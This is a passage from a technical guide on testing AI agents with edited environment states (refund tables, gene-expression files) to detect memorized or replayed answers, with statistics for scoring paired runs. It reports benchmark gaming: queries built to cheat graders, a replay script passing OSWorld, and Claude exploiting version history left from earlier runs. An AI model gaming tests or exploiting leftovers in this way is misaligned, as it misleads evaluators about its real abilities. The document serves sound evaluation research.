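An agent that looks for headphones or picks the second row is right in the original state and wrong after every edit. An agent that always refunds the highest price is wrong in the original state but right once A103 has arrived, so a tester who ran only that edited state would wrongly conclude that it had read the environment. This is a good reason to require success in both the original and the edited state.

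In the original state, choosing the highest-priced order fails because A103, a decoy, costs more than A102 but doesn't meet the condition. If A103 had cost $50, an agent that ignored delivery status would have refunded A102 and passed. The tester could still have caught that agent by marking A102 as in transit, because A102 would have the highest price in the table but the refund should go to A104.

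A tester can easily move the cue by accident. Suppose the tester swaps everything about A102 and A104 except their order numbers. A104 is now the right order, but it is also the headphones order, so the headphones agent still refunds the correct one. Swapping only the prices avoids this, because A104 then costs $75 and should get the refund while the headphones stay on A102. The correct amount is still $75, so the tester has to check the order number.

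None of these edits distinguishes the headphones agent from the one that picks the second row, because both always choose A102. To separate them, the tester can use a null edit, which moves the cue without changing the correct outcome. If the tester swaps only the product names of A102 and A104, the headphones agent switches to A104, while the second-row agent still chooses A102.

Watching an agent work also helps testers decide which cues to focus on. Gardner and colleagues had experts write edits without seeing any model's answers. They still consider it acceptable to try a model on a few early edits for this purpose, as long as the tester keeps this separate from writing the actual test.

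### How large an edit should be

If the tester changes only one field and the agent fails, there are few possible explanations. A small edit also keeps the state close to the original, which makes it more likely to trigger whatever the agent has memorized. Huang and colleagues asked for minimal edits for this reason. To check the resemblance, they used each edited problem as a query to search the 279 originals by similarity of meaning. The matching original almost always ranked first, for both simple and hard edits.

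A small edit can make a task much harder. With only a few keystrokes, some of the hard edits in MATH-Perturb raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large for trial and error. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that the hard edits add complexity as well as ruling out the old method. Changing numbers can have a large effect even when the task doesn't require a new method. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites a study of sensitivity to numbers that increased a single type of change step by step and found drops of up to 51.55%.

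Value and selection edits to records can usually avoid this problem. Swapping the prices of A102 and A104 keeps the same four prices and the same number of rows and delivered orders, so the edited table is no harder to read than the original. Adding 500 orders, one of which is the new correct choice, would also change the right outcome, but an agent that failed might have done so because it stopped reading after the first page.

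Procedure edits are harder to balance because a new procedure often adds work. The approval rule gives the agent a condition to apply and a form to fill in, and an agent could fail at either without having memorized anything. One solution is to reverse the edit, so that the original state requires approval above $70 and the edited state doesn't. The edit then makes the task easier, so added work can't explain why an agent still asks for approval.

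*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on 97 well-known puzzles, making each one trivial with a minimal edit. One puzzle involves 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because two of the groups would have to reach zero together. Each meeting changes the difference between any two groups by either 0 or 3, so those two groups would have to start a multiple of 3 apart, and the differences here are 2, 2 and 4. The edit changes 13 to 15, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon. Models that did well on the original puzzles often failed the easy versions, and tended to reuse reasoning from the originals.

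Even then, a model might have failed because it was bad at the easy problem. Malek and colleagues therefore rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles in unfamiliar settings with the same logic. The chameleons, for instance, became football fans who switch teams when they meet. Every model did better on the rewritten puzzles than on the ones that resembled the famous originals, so memorization explained at least part of the failure. A tester could do the same for the refund task by building a second shop with different products and order numbers, where the approval rule has applied from the start. If an agent follows the rule there but ignores it in the edited version of the first shop, the rule wasn't too hard for it.

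A tester can also try to measure difficulty directly. *RIDE* (2025) rewrites mathematics problems to make them harder and estimates their difficulty with item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to infer how hard a question is from who gets it right. *RIDE* argues that the number of steps in a solution is a poor measure of difficulty, because a model may find a shortcut and because some steps involve much harder arithmetic than others. A tester could instead use such estimates to keep only the edited tasks that are about as hard as the originals.

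## Working out the new correct outcome and checking the edit

Before running an agent on an edited state, the tester has to know the new correct outcome. The tester can find it by glancing at the table if there are four orders, but needs a program to compute it from the state if there are thousands.

### Computing the answer before and after the edit

For the refund task, the program keeps the delivered orders, finds the one with the highest price, and returns its number and price. The tester then follows four steps:

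1. Run the program on the original state and confirm that it returns the known answer, a refund of $75 on A102.
2. Choose an edit and write down the outcome it should produce. For marking A103 delivered, that is a refund of $90 on A103.
3. Apply the edit to a copy of the state and run the same program on the copy.
4. Keep the edit only if the program returns the predicted outcome. If it doesn't, the edit, the program or the prediction is wrong.

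The first step can reveal errors in a benchmark's answer key. Zhang and Li found 22 questions in a biology benchmark that a simple statistic could answer, such as which type of cell has the highest average activity of a given gene. They dropped four because the original data didn't support the benchmark's answers. On those four, an agent that repeated the benchmark's answers would have scored higher than one that read the data.

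Writing down a prediction can reveal bugs that don't show up in the original state. Suppose the program stores prices as text and compares them character by character, so that "100" counts as less than "62" because 1 comes before 6. Every original price has two digits, so the program correctly picks A102. If the tester reprices A102 to $100, the program wrongly picks A104. A tester who accepted that result would mark every competent agent wrong.

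Zhang and Li chose their statistics in advance, recomputed them on every edited file, and used a file only if the result changed as intended. Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026), who tested AI-written database queries in *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, checked their reference answers against a second, independent program. An error in the first program could otherwise affect both the original and edited answers.

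The four steps also work for null edits, where the predicted outcome is the original one. Ties need an extra check. If the tester reprices A104 to $75, it ties with A102, and the program returns whichever comes first in the table, even though either refund would be defensible. Shuffling the rows and running the program again will usually reveal the tie, because the answer changes with the order.

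### When the tester knows only part of the answer

For some tasks, no program can give the exact answer. The agent might have to estimate how much a discount raised sales, or search a catalogue that the tester can't see in full. The tester may still know that the edit must raise the answer, change it, or remove some items from it.

In *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs*, Segura, Parejo and colleagues (2018) describe six such relations between lists of results. They tested web APIs, which programs use to request data from one another, including those of Spotify and YouTube. They mostly changed the request, but the same relations apply when the tester changes the records instead. Suppose an agent has to list all delivered orders over $50, and in the original state these are A102 and A104.

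| Relation | Example edit | Requirement | A wrong agent that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Reprice A101 to $45 | Same orders in the same sequence | Always lists A102 and A104 |
| Equivalence | Reverse the rows | Same orders in any sequence | Always lists A102 and A104 |
| Subset | Mark A104 in transit | New list lies within the old one | Repeats the old list |
| Disjoint | Mark A103 delivered, and A102 and A104 in transit | The lists share no orders | Lists A101 the second time |
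| Complete | Split the table into two smaller shops | The two new lists together match the old one | Ignores delivery status every time |
| Difference | Mark A103 delivered | The only order added is A103 | Adds A103 but drops A102 |

Segura and colleagues planted 317 faults in four small APIs and used the relations to detect 302 of them. Some faults escaped at first because two identical lists satisfy the subset relation, so the researchers then required the new list to be strictly smaller. That would catch an agent that repeats the old list, but not one that drops A102 instead of A104. Seven of the 15 undetected faults made an API return either nothing or everything, whatever the request, and such output satisfies most of the relations. For example, an empty list is a subset of another empty list and shares no items with it.

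Segura and colleagues point out that any sensible manual test would catch an API that always returns nothing. Someone testing agents can guard against the same failure by checking the original run against its exact answer and using the weaker relation only for the edited run.

Checking only the relation between two totals can also let wrong answers pass. The delivered orders in the shop add up to $177, and marking A103 delivered raises the total to $267. An agent that then answers $12 passes if the tester requires only a different total, and one that answers $178 passes if the tester requires a higher total. Requiring a rise of exactly $90 is much stricter, but an agent whose answers are $10 too high both times still passes.

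*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) describes a test in which the expected size of the change is known in advance. The agent had to estimate an effect from a famous dataset whose accepted answer is $1,794. The researchers disguised the data and shifted the true effect by known amounts. The agent's estimates moved by about 80 cents for each dollar of the shift and almost never landed very close to $1,794, as they would have if the agent had been reciting the memorized answer.

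This is good evidence against recitation, but it doesn't show that the estimates were right. The agent in this test had only minimal instructions, and the researchers found reasonable accuracy only in a version with much more support. Even that version had a median error of 19% with one comparison group and 52% with another.

### Checking that the edited state is fair

Even when the reference answer is right, a test on an edited state can fail a good agent or pass a bad one, so the tester should check six things before running any agent.

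Linked records have to agree. If the order table lists A103 as delivered but the tracking page still shows it in transit, an agent that checks the tracking page will refund A102, and the tester will wrongly conclude that it repeated a memorized solution. Totals and counts can conflict in the same way. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), which swaps facts in a football database, changes linked fields such as country names and country codes together.

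The task must remain solvable after the edit. If the refund form rejects amounts above $80, no agent can refund $90 on A103, so all of them will fail whether or not they read the table. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) automated this check for DigiWorld, their benchmark of 15 simulated phone apps. For each combination of task and data, a program tests whether the necessary conditions hold, such as an account having enough money for a transfer.

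The task also has to be unfinished when the agent starts. If the edited shop already contains a $90 refund on A103, an agent that does nothing may pass. D'Oro and colleagues run the grader (the program that checks whether the agent succeeded) on each starting state and discard any state that already passes.

The edit shouldn't make the task much harder, which can easily happen. In *AndroidWorld*, a benchmark of tasks in real Android apps, Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024) had an agent record an expense under a given category. The agent could do this when the category was "Housing", which was visible on the screen, but consistently failed when it was "Food", which required scrolling sideways. If an edit moved the right choice off the screen in this way, the failure would look like replay. The tester can catch this by writing a scripted solution for both states and comparing how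 many screens, scrolls and clicks each needs.

The grader has to change along with the reference answer, or it will pass a stale answer, as in the flight-booking example. A less obvious mistake is to update the expected refund but keep comparing the other records with a saved copy of the original state. The grader will then treat A103's new status as damage done by the agent and fail a correct refund. The tester can try the grader on four scripted outcomes. The grader should pass the new refund alone, and fail the old refund, no refund, and the new refund with an unwanted change. Having people attempt the tasks also helps. Rawles and colleagues had six volunteers look for bugs while analysing the AndroidWorld tasks, and found and fixed more than 30.

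Finally, nothing in the environment should reveal the edit or preserve the old answer. If a saved report still lists A102 as the most expensive delivered order, an agent can read the environment and still give the old answer. A log entry recording a recent change to A103 points the agent to the one row that matters, so an agent that wouldn't otherwise have checked the table may pass. File names, caches and modification times can also reveal the edit. After an agent detected a swap from a name left in a file header, Zhang and Li passed every file, including the originals, through the same program.

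### How many edited states are enough

The best evidence on this question comes from research on text-to-SQL systems, which translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Testers often run the system's query and a correct one on a single database and compare the results. Rai and colleagues show how a wrong query can pass this test. Asked how many customers had bought groceries in 2025, their agent wrote a query that counted orders instead. Each of the ten customers in the database had placed one order, so the result was right. In an edited copy of the database, two more customers had placed five orders between them, so the correct answer was 12, but the query returned 15.

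Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, measured how many databases it takes to catch such mistakes. They started with the correct queries for 1,034 questions and generated an average of 94 near-misses for each. To make a near-miss, they changed a number, altered some text, replaced a comparison or a column name, or deleted part of the query. For example, if the correct query finds people aged 34 or over whose names contain "Alice", one near-miss finds people over 34 and another ignores the names. They made only one change at a time because two changes can cancel out. Changing "over 34" to "35 or over" alters both the comparison and the number, but the meaning stays the same for whole numbers.

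They then filled databases with random values and added the numbers and words from the correct query, along with close variants, to make borderline cases likely, such as a person aged exactly 34. A database distinguishes a near-miss from the correct query if the two return different results on it.

The database supplied with each question failed to distinguish 5% of the near-misses from the correct query. With 1,000 random databases, the researchers distinguished more than 99%, though they gained almost nothing after about the first 600. Most of the remaining near-misses meant the same as the correct query, but a few were real mistakes that only a rare coincidence would expose. For example, a table of dogs can separate "younger than average" from "no older than average" only if it includes a dog of exactly average age.

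Most of the 1,000 databases were redundant. Zhong and colleagues went through them in turn and kept a database only if it caught a near-miss that those already kept had missed, which left an average of 42 per query. They then used these test suites to grade the queries of 21 real systems and found that grading on the supplied databases alone had overstated accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average, and by 11 points on the hardest questions.

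Each near-miss query corresponds to a mistake an agent could make. Ignoring delivery status is like deleting a condition from the correct query, and picking the newest order is like using the wrong column. Asking for approval at exactly $70, when the policy requires it only above $70, is like using the wrong comparison. The near-misses don't include a query that always returns the same answer, which would correspond to an agent replaying a memorized solution, but any edit that changes the correct output will catch such an agent.

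A tester can therefore write out likely wrong policies and look for a small set of edits that catches them all. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) calls an edited database "discriminating" if a wrong query and the correct one give different results on it but the same result on the original data. The next table shows which edits discriminate in this sense. The switcher is the agent described earlier that avoids A102 whenever anything has changed.

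| Policy | Original | Mark A103 delivered | Mark A103 cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | A102, $75 | A103, $90 | A102, $75 |
| Always refund A102 for $75 | Pass | Fail (A102, $75) | Pass |
| Find the right order but always refund $75 | Pass | Fail (A103, $75) | Pass |
| Take the second-highest price in the table | Pass | Fail (A102, $75) | Pass |
| Count any order not in transit as delivered | Pass | Pass | Fail (A103, $90) |
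| Switcher | Pass | Pass | Fail (A104, $62) |

All five wrong policies pass in the original state, but two edits are enough to catch them. The second is a null edit, because neither an order in transit nor a cancelled one qualifies for the refund. A third edit would help only if it caught a wrong policy not on this list, such as one that ignores the refund policy page.

Using more test databases doesn't always catch more wrong queries. Osokin, Saparina and Yarullin (2022), in *Searching for Better Database Queries in the Outputs of Semantic Parsers*, found that the correct query returned nothing on many of Zhong and colleagues' random databases, so those databases couldn't distinguish it from a query that always returns nothing. On one set of geography questions, an average of 108 random databases per query caught only 52.6% of a new batch of near-misses, while the single supplied database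 caught 93.2%. Osokin and colleagues built smaller databases for each query and tried to make sure that at least one gave a non-empty result. An average of 1.6 of these per query caught 98.9%. An edit that leaves no order eligible for a refund is similarly weak, because an agent that gives up will pass.

Rai and colleagues wrote 1,814 queries with realistic bugs and 2,839 queries designed to cheat, for example by returning a fixed answer or selecting rows by fixed ID numbers. On one database, 29.5% of the buggy queries and 54.1% of the cheating ones passed. They then added two edited copies of the database, one with a new correct answer and one with the same answer but extra rows to expose a bug. The pass rates fell to 16.8% for the buggy queries and 1.9% for the cheating ones, and none of 2,847 correct queries failed.

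They also tried a single database as large as the original and both copies together. Only 7.8% of the buggy queries passed, but every cheating query did, whether it used a fixed answer or fixed IDs. A larger database makes it less likely that a wrong method will produce the right result by luck, but it can't catch a stored answer that is still correct. The cheating queries that passed on the two edited copies all used fixed IDs, and in each case the correct answer had changed while the IDs had stayed the same. Value edits such as repricing A102 can miss fixed IDs for the same reason.

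The remaining 16.8% shows the risk of relying on a few generic edits. When Rai and colleagues chose up to three copies with the known bugs in mind, only 1.5% of the buggy queries passed. They call this figure optimistic because a tester won't know every bug in advance.

Running time is the main obstacle to copying these methods. A database can run a query in a fraction of a second, so Zhong and colleagues could use 42 databases per query. An agent needs at least one new run for each edited state, and each run may take minutes. To reduce the number of runs, a tester can write the wrong policies as short scripts, run the scripts on hundreds of candidate edits, and run the agent only on the few edits needed to catch every wrong policy. The agent's pass rate on those edits won't estimate how often it errs in ordinary use, because the tester chose them to expose particular mistakes.

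### Task generators as a source of edited states

Some benchmarks can already produce new states automatically. AndroidWorld has 116 task templates across 20 apps. A random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, sets the details of each task and the records in the app. In one template, the agent has to report which events the user has on a given date. The generator adds events on that date and distracting events on other dates, and a rule keeps the distracting events from changing the answer. For questions like this, the generator computes the answer from the initial state by counting records, adding up values or copying a field.

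However, changing the seed of an AndroidWorld task usually changes the request along with the records, so two tasks with different seeds are not a matched pair. In many templates, the request contains all the new information. An agent told to text a particular message to a particular number can repeat the same taps and type in the new details. EchoPath, the replay system from Zhao and colleagues, can do this because it marks some parts of a stored procedure as changeable, such as text to type, and fills them in from the new request. Testing such a system on a hundred phone numbers would not show whether it reads the records.

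A new seed can also change the difficulty. When Rawles and colleagues ran an agent on the full set of tasks with three seeds, its success rates were 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. In the note-editing task, the agent has to add text under some seeds and replace it under others, and replacing takes more steps. A drop in success rate from one seed to another is therefore weak evidence of replay.

A tester can still use the generator by keeping the request the same and changing only the relevant records. In another AndroidWorld template, the agent has to report how many activities of a certain kind the user did this week. The tester can keep the request about running, add or remove a run, and get the new answer from the generator's counting function.

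DigiWorld makes this easier because it varies the task details, the data, the visual theme and the starting screen independently. A request to find the most recent transaction can stay the same while the data change. But the tester replaces a whole set of records at once, perhaps going from three contacts to 50, so a failure has many possible explanations. Changing the theme is a useful control because it can't change the correct answer. For Claude, changing the data moved the success rate by about 17 percentage points on average, but changing only the theme moved it by about 16.

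Publishing an edited state makes it possible to memorize that state too. D'Oro and colleagues demonstrated the risk with a script that replays one recorded success for each task without using any input from the screen. On OSWorld, a desktop benchmark with fixed starting states, the script scored 71.1%, slightly above the 70.6% scored by the model whose actions it replayed. On DigiWorld, where the states vary, it scored 6.9%.

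Recording a success is easy if the state never changes. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The same applies to an edited state once it is published. An agent with stored answers for both the original and edited states would need only one cue, such as the status of A103, to choose between them.

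The tester can publish the generator but should create new states from a secret seed for each round of testing. Rawles and colleagues used the seed 30 in their main experiments so that others could reproduce them, but anyone who reuses that seed gets the same tasks and records again. The tester also needs to check the new states. D'Oro and colleagues note that AndroidWorld prepares each task's starting conditions but does not automatically verify that every generated state is solvable, consistent and not already complete.

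## Running the pairs and scoring them

Once the edited state has passed its checks, the tester runs the agent on both the original and edited states and compares the outcomes. The two runs should differ only in the edit. The tester also needs to know how much the agent's results vary across repeated runs on the same state, because some pairs will fail by chance.

### Keeping everything else the same

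Each run should start from a clean copy of the environment. Anthropic warns that leftover files and cached data can make several runs fail for the same reason, or can help an agent unfairly. In some of the company's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts. Leftovers are an even bigger problem in a paired test. A run on the original shop leaves a refund on A102, and perhaps a note explaining it. An agent that finds the note during the second run may repeat the old refund, even though it would have read the order table without the note.

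The prompt, tools, time limit and model settings should also be the same in both states. Zhang and Li took particular care over this in their study of agents that analyse biological data. They started every run in a new sandbox, an isolated workspace, and gave its folder a random name. The agents had no web access and no memory of other runs, and the data files had the same names in every version. The researchers then searched the records of all 2,944 runs and found no sign that an agent had looked outside its sandbox or discovered the benchmark's answers.

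Even with these precautions, two runs on the same state can end differently. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested 12 configurations of coding agents, running each ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The gap between a configuration's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results still varied at temperature 0, a setting that in theory makes a model always choose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word). In one pair of runs at this setting, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. The agent then searched a single file in one run and failed, but searched a whole folder in the other and succeeded.

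Results on a single task can vary far more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. If the first run had used the original state and the second an edited one, the drop would have looked like a failure to notice the edit.

Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce random variation between runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that it changes the model's behaviour, so the tester is no longer measuring the agent that people will use. It may also turn a question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time into one that it always answers correctly. Running each state several times is better, though each extra run helps less. In an example where the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, Miller calculates that two runs per task reduce the variance of the average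 score by a third and four runs reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest depends on which tasks the tester chose. A tester who already runs each state four times will usually learn more from adding tasks than from adding runs.

The agent's surroundings can also make runs differ. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists timeouts, retry rules and ambiguous instructions among the causes. Alternating original and edited runs, rather than running them in separate batches, helps ensure that a slow server affects both equally.

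Null edits are used to test whether editing itself affects the agent. The tester measures how often the agent gives the same answer before and after a null edit, and how often it gives the same answer in two runs on the untouched original. If the first rate is much lower, the edit is affecting the agent even though the correct answer hasn't changed. Zhang and Li found 98% agreement in both comparisons for the Claude agents.

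### Three scores for a pair

Joint pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the agent is right in both the original and the edited state. Gardner and colleagues used the same score for their contrast sets and called it contrast consistency. Two other scores use only the edited runs: the edit-following rate is the share that reach the new correct outcome, and the stale-answer rate is the share that return the old one. After the tester marks A103 delivered, a refund of $90 on A103 counts towards the edit-following rate, and a refund of $75 on A102 counts towards the stale-answer rate. A refund on A104, or no refund at all, counts towards neither.

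The tester should also report the stale-answer rate for only the pairs where the agent got the original task right, because an agent that fails the original task has shown no sign of having a correct answer to repeat.

Joint pair accuracy can't be worked out from the two separate success rates. Suppose an agent is right in 90 of 100 original runs and 70 of the 100 matching edited runs. The number of pairs it gets right depends on whether its failures fall in the same pairs:

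| Result of the pair | Failures overlap as much as possible | Failures never overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both states | 70 | 60 |
| Right only in the original | 20 | 30 |
| Right only in the edited state | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong in both states | 10 | 0 |

Joint pair accuracy can therefore be anything from 60% to 70%. In general, if p and q are the success rates on the original and edited states, joint pair accuracy J satisfies

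p + q − 1 ≤ J ≤ the smaller of p and q

and J can't be below zero. A tester who publishes only p and q leaves readers unable to tell how many pairs the agent got right.

### Allowing for chance

An agent that has memorized nothing will still fail some pairs. If it succeeds 80% of the time on each state, independently, it will succeed on both states in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. A tester who expected 80% would wrongly attribute the 16-point gap to memorization.

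The fair comparison is with pairs of runs on the same state. The tester runs the original state several times and calculates how often two runs both succeed. Researchers write the chance that k runs all succeed as pass^k, so this baseline is pass^2. If an agent succeeds in c of its m runs on a task, the formula that Bjarnason and colleagues use gives

pass^2 = c(c − 1) / (m(m − 1))

and the tester averages the result over all tasks. For an agent that succeeds in four of five runs on one task, it is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 60%.

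Squaring an agent's average success rate underestimates how often it succeeds twice in a row, because some tasks are harder than others. An agent that always solves 80 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 20 averages 80%, but it succeeds twice in a row on 80% of tasks rather than the 64% that squaring gives. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, based on the model Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of tasks in an average run. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its chance of solving a task five times in a row would have been about 10%, but the measured figure was 49.1%.

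When each state has several runs, the tester can estimate joint pair accuracy for a task by multiplying the two success rates. Suppose the agent succeeds in four of five runs on the original shop and two of five on the edited one. Joint pair accuracy is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%, against a baseline of 60%. If all three failed runs on the edited shop refunded A102, the agent may be replaying, but if they refunded various other orders, the edited task may just be harder. Ten runs on one task are too few to decide, and stale answers can have causes other than memorization. For example, an agent that picked one of the four orders at random would choose A102 a quarter of the time.

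AppWorld, an existing benchmark that simulates services such as email, calendars and music apps, already scores groups of related tasks together. According to *SkillForge* (2026), each AppWorld scenario has three variants with different requirements and starting states, and "scenario goal completion" is the share of scenarios in which an agent completes all three. An agent that always produced the same outcome would fail a scenario whose variants required different ones. But as in AndroidWorld, the request can change along with the state, so an agent may pass by filling new details into stored steps. In an example from *AppWorld-UL* (2026), the user asks for a shirt whose colour and size vary between variants. An inconsistent agent is also more likely to fail at least one of three variants by chance than one of two. If it independently succeeds 80% of the time on each variant, it will complete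 all three in only 51% of scenarios.

### Choosing a test and an interval

If the tester has one run per state, McNemar's test can show whether success fell after the edit by more than chance would explain. It uses only the pairs in which exactly one of the two runs succeeded. If the edit made no difference, these pairs should split about evenly, like coin tosses. In the table of 100 pairs, the column with overlapping failures has 20 such pairs, all of them right only in the original. Chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 500,000 tries. The other column splits 30 to 10, which would happen by chance about once in 450 tries. A convincing result needs at least six such pairs, because five would all go the same way by chance one time in 16.

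With several runs per state, the tester can calculate the change in success rate for each task and use a sign-flip test. The test randomly reverses the direction of each task's change many times and counts how often the average change is at least as large as the real one. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that performs this test.

The tester can put a confidence interval around a score with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the results and recalculates the score. Each draw should take whole tasks, with all their runs and edits, because runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Treating them as independent can make a result look far more certain than it is. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if every question were independent.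 The same bootstrap works for the gap between joint pair accuracy and the pass^2 baseline, if the tester calculates the gap separately for each task.

The usual confidence intervals can be too narrow when the set of tasks is small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with a known success rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and ordinary bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. If an agent gets every question right, the usual interval shrinks to a single point, as if the result were certain. For a simple success rate, the paper recommends the Wilson score interval or a Bayesian one. If an agent follows the edit in all 18 tasks, with one run each, the Wilson interval runs from 82% to 100%.

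### Three versions of the same biological data

Zhang and Li published the most complete test of this kind in October 2026. In one question, the agent must pick which of four genes identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in human hamstring tendon. It receives a file recording how active each gene is in each cell. The correct answer is PECAM1, a well-known marker of these cells.

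The statistic that the researchers registered in advance for this question takes each gene's average activity in endothelial cells and subtracts its average in all other cells. The gene with the largest difference is the answer. They then made three versions of the file:

- The null version shuffles the order of the cells and genes and renames the cells and donors. The answer is still PECAM1.
- The withdrawal version deletes PECAM1, so the data no longer settle the question.
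- The flip version swaps the values of PECAM1 and another option, PAX7, in every cell. The answer is now PAX7.

The flip is an edit that changes the correct output. An agent could read any of the several copies of the measurements in the files, so the researchers edited every copy and recomputed the statistic on both the processed data and the raw counts.

After an agent detected a swap from a file header, the researchers standardized the headers in every version. They also removed ready-made summaries that would still have shown the original evidence.

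The tests used 18 questions of this kind from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies of individual cells, and four artificial-data problems from GeneBench-Pro, a genetics benchmark. Three Claude models and two GPT models each answered every version of every question three times. Biomni, an agent built for biology, ran once with one of the Claude models.

The main score is evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA). Write E for the original data, W for the withdrawal version and F for the flip version. Let a(E) be the agent's answer on E, and let c and c′ be the correct answers before and after the flip. Then

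EGA = Pr[ a(E) = c and (a(W) ≠ c or the agent flags W) and a(F) = c′ ]

An agent flags W by stating that the data don't support an answer. Joint pair accuracy uses only the first and last conditions. The middle condition requires the agent to react when its evidence disappears.

The table shows the results for the 18 questions, in percent.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed the flip | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
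|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100 | Not tested | 67 | 39 |

The three Claude agents had an average accuracy of 95% with the data and 83% without it. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. When the data was changed so that the right answer changed, they gave the new answer in 61% of runs and the old one in 30%. Chance can't explain much of this, since the same agents gave the same answer in 98% of repeated runs on the original data.

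In most of the runs where an agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict between the data and well-established biology, so these agents probably weren't distrusting the data as a scientist reasonably might. The agents also did only slightly better, at 67%, when the reversed data showed something biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cells.

### Derived, eliminated and recalled answers

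Zhang and Li also used the edited versions to sort the correct answers by how the agent had probably reached them.

| Pattern | After withdrawal | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Derived | Changes the answer or flags the data | Gives the new answer |
| Eliminated | Keeps the old answer without flagging | Gives the new answer |
| Recalled | Keeps the old answer without flagging | Keeps the old answer |

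The remaining correct answers came from agents that reacted to the withdrawal but kept the old answer after the flip, or that gave a third answer after the flip. Fewer than half of the correct answers were derived, about a fifth were eliminated and about a fifth were recalled. On the tendon question, all 16 runs on the original data were correct, and the researchers classed three as derived, two as eliminated and 11 as recalled.

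These labels describe patterns of answers and may not match how the agent reached its answer in a particular run. After the researchers deleted PECAM1, Claude Opus noted that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". Opus reasoned by elimination, but the answer counts as recalled because Opus also kept PECAM1 after the flip.

An agent that chooses by elimination may still have read the data. It can check the three remaining genes, see that none fits and sensibly choose the fourth. EGA is therefore too strict a measure of whether agents follow changed records. The Claude agents' joint pair accuracy is roughly 56% to 61%, calculated with the formula for J from their accuracy of 95% and flip-following rate of 61%. The withdrawal condition accounts for the other 15 to 20 points of the fall to 41%.

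The questions also forced the agents to choose, since no option said that the data were insufficient. In 35% of the Claude runs after withdrawal, the agent stated that the question couldn't be answered from the data, but in 84% of those runs it still chose the original answer. Zhang and Li repeated the test with an option for insufficient data. The agents never chose it on the original data, but they chose it in 57% of withdrawal runs. Adding the option reduced the benchmark's credit for the original answer from 77% to 31% after withdrawal, but only from 30% to 21% after the flip. The forced choice therefore explains much of the withdrawal result and less of the flip result, where a correct option was already available.

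With only 18 questions, the figures for individual models are imprecise. A bootstrap that resamples whole questions gives a 95% interval of 39% to 80% for how often Opus followed the flip. Treating its 54 runs as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval of about 46% to 72%. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, given what Bowyer and colleagues found about small samples. Haiku was the least accurate agent and had the highest EGA, but with six agents this reversal could be due to chance. Part of Haiku's lead came from switching answers after withdrawal without saying that evidence was missing. When the researchers required an explicit flag, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

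The 18 questions are also a selected group. Of the benchmark's 193 questions, the researchers could use only those they could answer with a single statistic computed from the supplied data.

### Hiding the gene names

The agents might have kept their old answers because they couldn't analyse the data, or because they already knew the biology. The test with hidden gene names distinguishes between these explanations because Zhang and Li replaced each name with a meaningless code in both the data and the text but kept the evidence the same. The table gives fuller results, in percent, for the Claude agents on those ten questions.

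| Measure | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with data | 94 | 91 |
| Accuracy without data | 87 | 27 |
| Followed the flip | 58 | 93 |
| Gave the stale answer after the flip | 36 | 4 |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39 | 69 |

With the gene names hidden, the agents could do little better than guess unless they used the data. When they had the data, they were almost as accurate as before, so they could clearly do the analysis. They also now followed the flip nearly every time. The two GPT models changed in the same way. This is strong evidence that prior knowledge had been interfering with the agents' use of the data, although hiding the names also removed other clues to what the genes do.

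The agents still chose withdrawn answers when the names were hidden. They received 52% of the credit for the original answer after its gene had been deleted, compared with 79% when the names were visible. They often checked the three remaining codes, found that none fitted and chose the missing one.

### Graders that reward stale answers

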